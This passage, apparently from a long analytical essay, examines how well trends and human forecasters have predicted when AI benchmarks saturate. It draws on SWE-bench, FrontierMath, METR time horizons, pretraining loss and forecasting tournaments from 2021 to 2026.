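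OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or 3.9 a year in log-odds. Coding ability evidently kept improving quickly while the score on the older benchmark rose slowly.

Published error rates need checking before they are used as ceilings on scores. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives rates of faulty questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. The share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark would then be much lower. This reading fits the scores better, since leading models get well over 90%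 on GSM8K.

The same publication reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The share of problems solved was 81% at the end of 2025, so a forecaster who mixed up the two scales would have thought that the benchmark was finished.

### Sixty benchmarks at once

Twelve famous benchmarks are a small and unusual sample. Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 (48%). The index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, so scores on some of the 29 may have stagnated well below the benchmarks' ceilings.

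They then looked for properties that might make a benchmark last longer:

| Property | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Age | Older benchmarks somewhat more saturated |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks less saturated |
| Questions curated by experts | Less saturated at a similar age |
| Hidden test questions | No clear difference |
| Written answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference |
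| Several languages | Less saturated, but also younger |
| Citations | No clear effect after allowing for age |

Age had a surprisingly weak effect on saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. If every benchmark steadily approached saturation, nearly all of the oldest ones would be saturated. The most likely explanation is how the sample was selected. Most of the 60 benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports from AI developers between 2022 and late 2025. A benchmark that saturated in 2020 would have dropped out of those reports, leaving the old benchmarks that were still useful. Forecasters therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how likely a new benchmark is to saturate within five years.

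The effect of size is partly built into the index. In the earlier example, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 89% gave an index of 0.91 on 300 questions. On 10,000 questions, the same scores give 0.59. More questions let researchers distinguish between models with closer scores, but they don't delay when the best model reaches 90%.

The evidence on expert curation is more encouraging for people who build benchmarks, but it is limited because expert-curated benchmarks were generally younger and synthetic ones were too recent to judge. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 passed 90% in December 2025, a month after the end of the period from which they drew their developer reports.

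Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones and concluded that hiding the test questions doesn't protect a benchmark by itself. FrontierMath Tier 4 is consistent with that, since models finished it in 14 months although most of its problems were private. But four cases are too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The SWE-bench audit also shows that public answers can inflate scores.

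### Which benchmarks get a finishing date

Benchmark designers largely choose the first score themselves. They aim for tasks that look just out of reach, because a test is of little use for tracking progress if models already pass it, or for comparing models if none will pass it for decades. Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. The first score was low, at 8%, because of this filter, and a stricter or looser filter would have produced a different score from the same pool of questions.

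Benchmark designers also misjudge how hard their tasks will be for models. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models have to recreate existing programs without seeing their code. He says on Epoch's podcast that he meant it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. Burnham recommends publishing a few hard sample tasks first and moving on to another project if models solve them. This is good advice, but it means that the benchmarks models would saturate fastest may never be completed and published, leaving them out of the record.

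The slowest benchmarks may also be missing from the data. Ott and colleagues found that many benchmarks never came into wide use. When researchers stop testing new models on a benchmark, the record ends at its last score, and nobody learns when models would have reached 90%. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents from AI developers, but most did not meet their requirements, which included regular use and an up-to-date list of scores. They left out BIG-Bench, a large and well-known collection of language tasks, for lack of suitable data.

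A table of completed benchmarks is therefore missing cases at both ends. The missing slow cases matter more to someone with a benchmark at 5%, who doesn't yet know whether it will progress like FrontierMath Tier 4 or fade from use at 15%. The log-odds comparison reduced this problem by including unfinished benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, but didn't remove it, because both are popular enough for companies to keep reporting their scores.

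*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark that is now at this early stage. It consists of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in a form that a computer can check, for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero.

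If the score rises as fast as it did on the five benchmarks that started between 2% and 8%, it will reach 90% between late 2027 and early 2030. But people had already solved the tasks on those five benchmarks before any model attempted them, whereas nobody has solved these 68 problems, which Bloom chose partly because they are hard. AI models have recently settled several famous open problems, so a fast rise is quite possible. Models might also solve half of the 68 within a year or two and take much longer to solve the rest, in which case a forecast based on the early rise would again be wrong.

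## Can trends in model capability predict benchmark scores?

A new benchmark has only a handful of scores, but researchers have years of results for language models on other tests. Some forecasters use this longer record to predict how capable the best models will be in general, and then estimate how such models would do on the benchmark.

### From capability to score

The usual formula is

y = σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)).

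Here y is the score as a fraction of the maximum, x is a measure that should predict it, and a and b are constants that the forecaster fits to past results. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The log-odds of y equal ax + b, which is a straight line in x. This formula generalizes the earlier logistic curve, because x need not be time.

Forecasters have mainly used three kinds of variables to predict benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually on a logarithmic scale. Release date is easier to find and stands in for growing compute and better methods. A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one number.

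A one-step forecast relates compute or date directly to the score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) discard every model that scored lower than an earlier one (or, when the input is compute, lower than one trained with less compute). They use the remaining models to fit a and b in the line ax + b, where x represents compute or date. They then extend the line to a future value of x and convert the result to a score.

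A two-step forecast goes through a capability index, z:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The first equation describes how fast the frontier of general capability rises, and the second describes how general capability translates into a score on this benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues fit the first equation only to record-setting models, but fit the second to all models because they expect weak and strong models to follow the same relationship.

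Substituting one equation into the other gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f). If x is the date, this is a logistic curve over time, as in the one-step version. Two-step forecasting therefore still assumes that progress is logistic, and differs only in estimating the growth rate, ec, from more data. The forecaster can take c from years of results on other tests, and needs the new benchmark only for e and f.

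With a benchmark at 5%, e is the weak link. Suppose that the best model's index is 150 and that the frontier rises by 15 points a year. On a new benchmark of 300 questions, the best model scores 5% and an older model, with an index of 140, scores 1%. The log-odds have risen by 1.65 over 10 index points, or 0.165 per point. Going from 5% to 90% takes 5.14 in log-odds, so

5.14 ÷ 0.165 = 31 index points, or 2.1 years.

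If the older model had solved six questions instead of three, for a score of 2%, the estimate would be 54 index points, or 3.6 years. A difference of three questions can therefore make the date uncertain by a year and a half, even if the forecaster knows the trend in general capability very well.

### Tests on past models

In an early test in 2024, David Owen fitted scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to training compute alone, then extended the fit to models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on a group of hard tasks and about 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a broad benchmark should be easier to forecast than one that tests a single skill.

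Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly, one from compute and one from release date. The other four first predicted one of two indices, then used it to predict the benchmark score. The first index, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. When testing PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were trying to predict. The second index is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

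These are the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points (root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight):

| Input | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used the date to predict PC-1, then used PC-1 to predict the benchmark score. An intermediate step doesn't always help, because using compute to predict Elo and then Elo to predict the score was much worse than predicting the score directly from compute. The methods were tested on few frontier models, so their ranking may be partly due to chance.

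Pimpale and colleagues also predicted scores from models' actual PC-1 values instead of forecast ones, which left the conversion to a score as the only source of error. The typical error was still 6.8 points. This test covered all models, not just frontier ones, so its result isn't strictly comparable to the 8.2-point error, but the two figures suggest that most of that error came from the conversion rather than from forecasting capability.

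An error of 8 points is large for such short test windows, some of which were only two months long. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with similar limits, using about 7,000 openly available models and the same six benchmarks. Many developers start from the same base model and train it further in different ways, with very different results. The researchers therefore used a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute to estimate the score that 98% of models should fall below at each level of compute. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later.

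On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models were supposed to beat the boundary, so a two-point error could mean that twice as many did, or none. On the hardest problems from MATH, newer models kept getting better results from the same compute, so the old boundary was too low. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error was 2.2 points for the logistic boundary and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

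Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary only within the range of compute it was fitted to. They estimate that 10^24 operations are enough to score 54% on the hard MATH problems, but they didn't test a forecast for ten times as much compute. Predicting when a model will reach a score would also require a forecast of compute, and most leading companies no longer publish how much they use.

### Three forecasts with dates

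In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores on three benchmarks that test models as agents, which can run programs and work through many steps. They used the date to predict Elo ratings and the ratings to predict benchmark scores, because almost every leading model had an Elo rating. The benchmarks include Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

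| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Target | Forecast date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The first two rows assume that developers get the most out of each model with specialised tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. Assuming the simple setup delays the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years, to January 2028.

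At the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 81%, six points below the forecast. The forecast curve passed 81% around September, so models were three or four months behind it. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, was also too optimistic about this benchmark. Aaron Staley pointed out in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that the scenario had scores reaching 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best was about 75%.

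The most likely source of error is Pimpale and colleagues' assumption that a perfect model would score 100%. If the flawed problems that OpenAI later found could be solved only by remembering the answers, the real maximum was about 84%, and greater capability alone could not have raised scores to 87%. OpenAI stopped reporting the score a month before the forecast date for 90%.

The Cybench forecast seems to have been too slow. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved nearly all of the challenges when given 30 attempts at each. That was two months before the start of the forecast range for reaching 90%, although a single attempt at each challenge is a stricter test. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and might therefore underestimate progress.

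The closest evidence for RE-Bench comes from METR, which built the benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is consistent with the forecast of December 2026, but the tasks differ from those in RE-Bench, and the forecast's range is almost eight years wide, so it would be hard to contradict.

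### Joining benchmarks on one scale

PC-1 and Elo both have drawbacks as measures of general capability. PC-1 stops rising once models saturate the benchmarks it combines. Elo has no ceiling, but it only measures a model relative to the others on the site at the time.

Epoch AI takes a different approach, which lets old benchmarks drop out and new ones take over. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

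score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

A statistical procedure then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The first version used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and no model had to be tested on every benchmark.

Two benchmarks with a slope of 1 can illustrate how benchmarks are linked. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one, so the hard one is 2.94 units more difficult. Model B scores 95% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 2.94 units above that benchmark's difficulty and 5.9 units above Model A. Its score on the easy benchmark is nearly 100%, too high to show much about how capable it is. Neither benchmark could have measured the whole gap alone, because each is informative only when models score in the middle of its range.

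The links between benchmarks depend on the models tested on both. If few of those models score in the middle of both benchmarks, the estimated difference in difficulty may be wrong, and that error shifts the capability estimate of every later model. Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks without making the models more capable in general. A single capability score also can't show that a model is strong at mathematics but weak at something else.

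The slope of a benchmark's scores against model capability reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty, and it is steep when they are all about equally hard. A first score of 5% is not enough to estimate the slope, even when combined with data from many other benchmarks. That requires testing models of different ability on the new benchmark.

The index is better for detecting whether progress in general is speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, the published version of this scale, rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. When Epoch AI compared four measures of progress, it found an acceleration in three, mostly covering programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which tested models without tools, showed no clear change, but it had only about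 a year of earlier data, so a change would have been hard to detect.

A forecaster who converts the index into a score should check whether the new benchmark resembles the ones behind the index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November 2026 tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A rise in the index driven by programming tasks would give little evidence of when models will design useful evaluations.

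### The time horizon as a public test

METR's time horizon is the best-known capability trend in AI. Like Moore's law, it provides a forecast that anyone could check as new models came out. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

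Since 2019 this length had doubled about every seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. After t months, a doubling time of D months implies

time horizon = 2^(t/D) hours.

The table compares both rates with what METR later measured:

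| Best model | Measured | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Months ahead of the seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.0 | 6.7 | 14 |
| Public models, November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new tasks | 7.2 | 32 | 13 |

CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that several leading models of 2025 arrived one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend, a small error for a forecast. By early 2026 the error was more than a year. The trend had predicted a 27-hour time horizon for December 2027.

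The four-month trend did far better, but choosing it in March 2025 would have meant relying on about one year of data instead of six. The recent rate was also hard to estimate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days (six months) in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster who used 185 days would have expected a time horizon of about 10 hours by November 2026.

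Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that rate had held since March 2025, the time horizon would be 47 hours instead of 27. Either time horizons doubled more slowly at first, or they are shorter on the new tasks than they would have been on the old ones.

METR had to change the tasks because too few were still hard for models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. METR's 12-hour estimate of the model's time horizon had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate for the model from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Even the 5-hour lower end of the 95% range was about six months ahead of the trend of time horizons doubling every seven months.

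The newer tasks are much longer, and human times for long tasks are less reliable because METR often has to estimate them instead of paying someone to do the work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the existing data allowing for this kind of uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the human times on the new tasks were too long by that much, a time horizon of 27 hours would become 12 hours. That is still well above the 7 hours implied by the original trend, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. To settle this, METR would need to compare a range of old and new models on both sets of tasks.

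Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its time horizon. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Multiplying the human time by ten also doesn't always make a task harder by the same amount, as Nguyen and Fithian found for shorter tasks.

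*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a further problem with very long tasks. A month of programming can usually be divided into smaller pieces that different people could do, while an hour spent finding one bug cannot. A model that can reliably do two-week tasks might therefore be able to do much longer ones by splitting them up, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

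In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours and assumed slightly more than two doublings. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her first forecast. Her second guess could still be right, because it was about tasks like METR's older ones, and nobody can now measure such long time horizons on those tasks. But reacting to one very noisy result may have made her forecast worse.

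### A sudden change in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It ought to be a good input for forecasts because it usually falls smoothly as compute grows and doesn't depend on flawed answer keys or noisy measurements of how long tasks take people.

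In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls further in nine months than it would in five years at the old rate, so a forecast made in January 2026 by extending the old line would soon have been wrong by years.

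The size of the break depends on how one fits the trend, because there are few models after it. METR's range is four to ten times, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions other doubts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort a score averaged over tokens. But that change came in 2024, so it could make the earlier slope look too flat without producing a bend in 2026.

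The break may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss should end once those accumulated benefits have been released. Anthropic's loss gives this some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

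Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. The reverse happened earlier, when benchmark scores rose quickly while OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error.

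A two-step forecast from loss would therefore have predicted almost no progress on GPQA Diamond during 2024, when the best score rose from about 40% to 88%. It might then have predicted a burst of progress in 2026 much larger than the one in the capability indices. Loss is a precise measure, but it covers only one of the factors that determine a benchmark score.

### Steady trends and breaks

One reason to trust trends is that progress has been quite regular between breaks. Epoch AI's index rose in nearly a straight line for about two years before April 2024, and did so again afterwards. The time horizon stayed within three months of its old trend until at least August 2025. Forecasters may also find out quickly when a trend breaks. In Epoch AI's simulations, its method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. The simulated accelerations were sudden, though,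 and real ones may be more gradual and harder to spot.

Some apparent breaks may also be the same event at different companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's capability trend had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. But METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

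The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's trend showed no change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. On this view, the trend should now be steady again. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, progress could keep accelerating, and a straight-line forecast would not stay accurate for long.

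The case that breaks dominate depends on the forecast horizon. Suppose that breaks arrive at random, on average once every m months. The chance that a forecast k months ahead runs into none is

e^(−k/m).

If only the 2024 break in the industry-wide index counts, the rate is about one break every four years. At that rate, a six-month forecast has an 88% chance of avoiding a break, and a two-year forecast has a 61% chance. If the later changes at Anthropic and in OpenAI's loss count as separate breaks, the rate rises to roughly one every 16 months, and the chances fall to 69% and 22%. These figures are rough because they rest on one to three events, and people looked for breaks after seeing the data. But benchmarks that started below 10% have often taken one to three years to reach 90%, so a forecast made from a 5% score has a good chance of covering a period with at least one break.

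A break in the trend causes the largest forecast error when it comes early. Suppose a benchmark is forecast to be completed in two years. If the rate of progress doubles after six months, the remaining 18 months shrink to nine, and models complete the benchmark nine months early. If the rate doubles after 18 months, they complete it only three months early. Every break described here was an acceleration, so trend forecasts of capability have tended to give dates that were too late. Progress could also slow, for example if companies can't keep increasing compute, and a forecaster who had moved every date forward to allow for past accelerations would then give dates that were too early.

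## How accurate have people been at forecasting benchmark scores?

People can consider information that a fitted trend leaves out, such as an unreleased model or a promising new method, so they might anticipate when progress will speed up or slow down. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of benchmark scores and later checked them against the results.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. They gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were their central forecasts for 2022:

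| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something-Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Forecasters expected the MATH score to rise about 6 points from 6.9%, but it rose 43. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The other two results were within the range forecasters considered plausible, and on adversarial CIFAR-10 they overestimated progress. So they underestimated progress in language models but not in machine learning generally.

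The same forecasters expected models to pass 50% on MATH by June 2025, about three years later than they did. The error in the 2022 score was partly an accident of timing. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which appeared on 30 June 2022, the date used to score the contest. If Google had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. Models would still have passed 50% about three years earlier than forecast.

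Hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, so the 6.9% was weak evidence of what existing methods could achieve. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. That precedent would have justified giving a score of 50% on MATH more than a tiny chance, though one example picked out afterwards wouldn't have justified making it the central forecast.

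Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. That can't be the main explanation, because Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to a group of forecasters with a strong record, who could enter any distribution they liked, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3% even by then. Steinhardt hadn't done better, since he had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high.

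### A better second year

In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had slightly overestimated MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and underestimated MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. The combined public forecast on the website Metaculus predicted slightly more progress than his did and was slightly more accurate overall.

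Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. In July 2022, their central forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would already give about 74%, so their forecast was lower than what was already achievable.

He made his own forecasts partly by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimating how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data, and he did not consider that a new record-holding model might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. A list like this makes it harder to overlook progress already within reach. Still, two good forecasts are not much evidence for the method, and everyone forecasting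 that July had just seen how wrong low forecasts could be.

Some of the uncertainty was only about results that companies hadn't yet published. One participant declined to forecast MMLU because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The contest's ban on calculators also mattered, since a version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3% on MATH by August 2023.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

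The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four on AI. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual outcome was:

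| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

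The superforecasters' forecasts may have been low partly because they weren't following the field closely. They initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva, released close to the deadline for those forecasts, had already scored 50.3%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a lot in the tournament's later stage.

The experts may have been more accurate about AI because they expected more technological progress in general, rather than because they were better informed. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts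 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat the extrapolation. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which suits simple extrapolation, so the comparison doesn't show that extrapolation would have been more accurate on the AI benchmarks alone.

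### The survey for 2025

Two years later, a different crowd did much better. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI published an analysis in January 2026. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the starting scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. (The 0.61 on RE-Bench came from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

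| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
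| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, apparently because two errors cancelled out. According to Epoch AI, the median was around 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and around 10% too high among those who answered after it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that there were 138 people in the first group and 275 in the second. The later group had good reason to raise its forecasts but raised them too far. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI's best result for the model was 18.7%, and the survey used Epoch AI's results for the final score.

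The RE-Bench and OSWorld comparisons are less clean than they look in the table. The final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores measure somewhat different things.

About 40% of respondents, or slightly fewer, also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These forecasts were much better calibrated than those from 2021, when two of the four results fell far out in the tails, though people who give a range may be better forecasters than those who don't.

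### Too low on Cybench, too high on SWE-bench

Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts, though only a few dozen respondents explained their answers. Some said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The second reason can't explain all of the error, because the statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues didn't account for companies hiding their results and was still nearly as low, at 66%. That method also left out reasoning models, and some respondents may have underestimated those too.

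For SWE-bench Verified, the respondents' forecast of 88% was again close to the statistical forecast of 87%, and both were too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks and that companies were working hard to raise this score. Some also argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve.

This last argument depends on the ceiling. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a score of 72% is still rising at about 80% of the curve's maximum speed. If the ceiling is 84%, as OpenAI's later audit suggested it might be, the steep part of the curve is already over at 72%, where the score is rising at only half the maximum speed and has just 12 points left to gain.

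Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held the score down. It cited estimates that only 5 to 10% of the questions were flawed, and noted that 87% had been solved by at least one model. But Epoch wrote this before OpenAI's audit, and models had memorised some of the answers, so the highest possible score for a model that has to work out the answers could be below 87%.

On RE-Bench, people were clearly more accurate than the statistical forecast of 0.73. However, some respondents predicted scores higher than is possible, apparently without considering the limit, which Epoch AI calculates is about 1.82.

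Epoch AI's analyst made a different mistake on FrontierMath. He expected a score clearly above 50%, and thought 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so he reasoned that models able to do most graduate-level problems would solve about three-quarters of the benchmark. But the levels described how hard the problems were for people, and models didn't solve them in that order.

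### Forecasters who expected too much

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts from the *AI 2027* scenario and found that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. SWE-bench Verified was one of the larger misses. By mid-2025, the score had risen only about a fifth as much as predicted.

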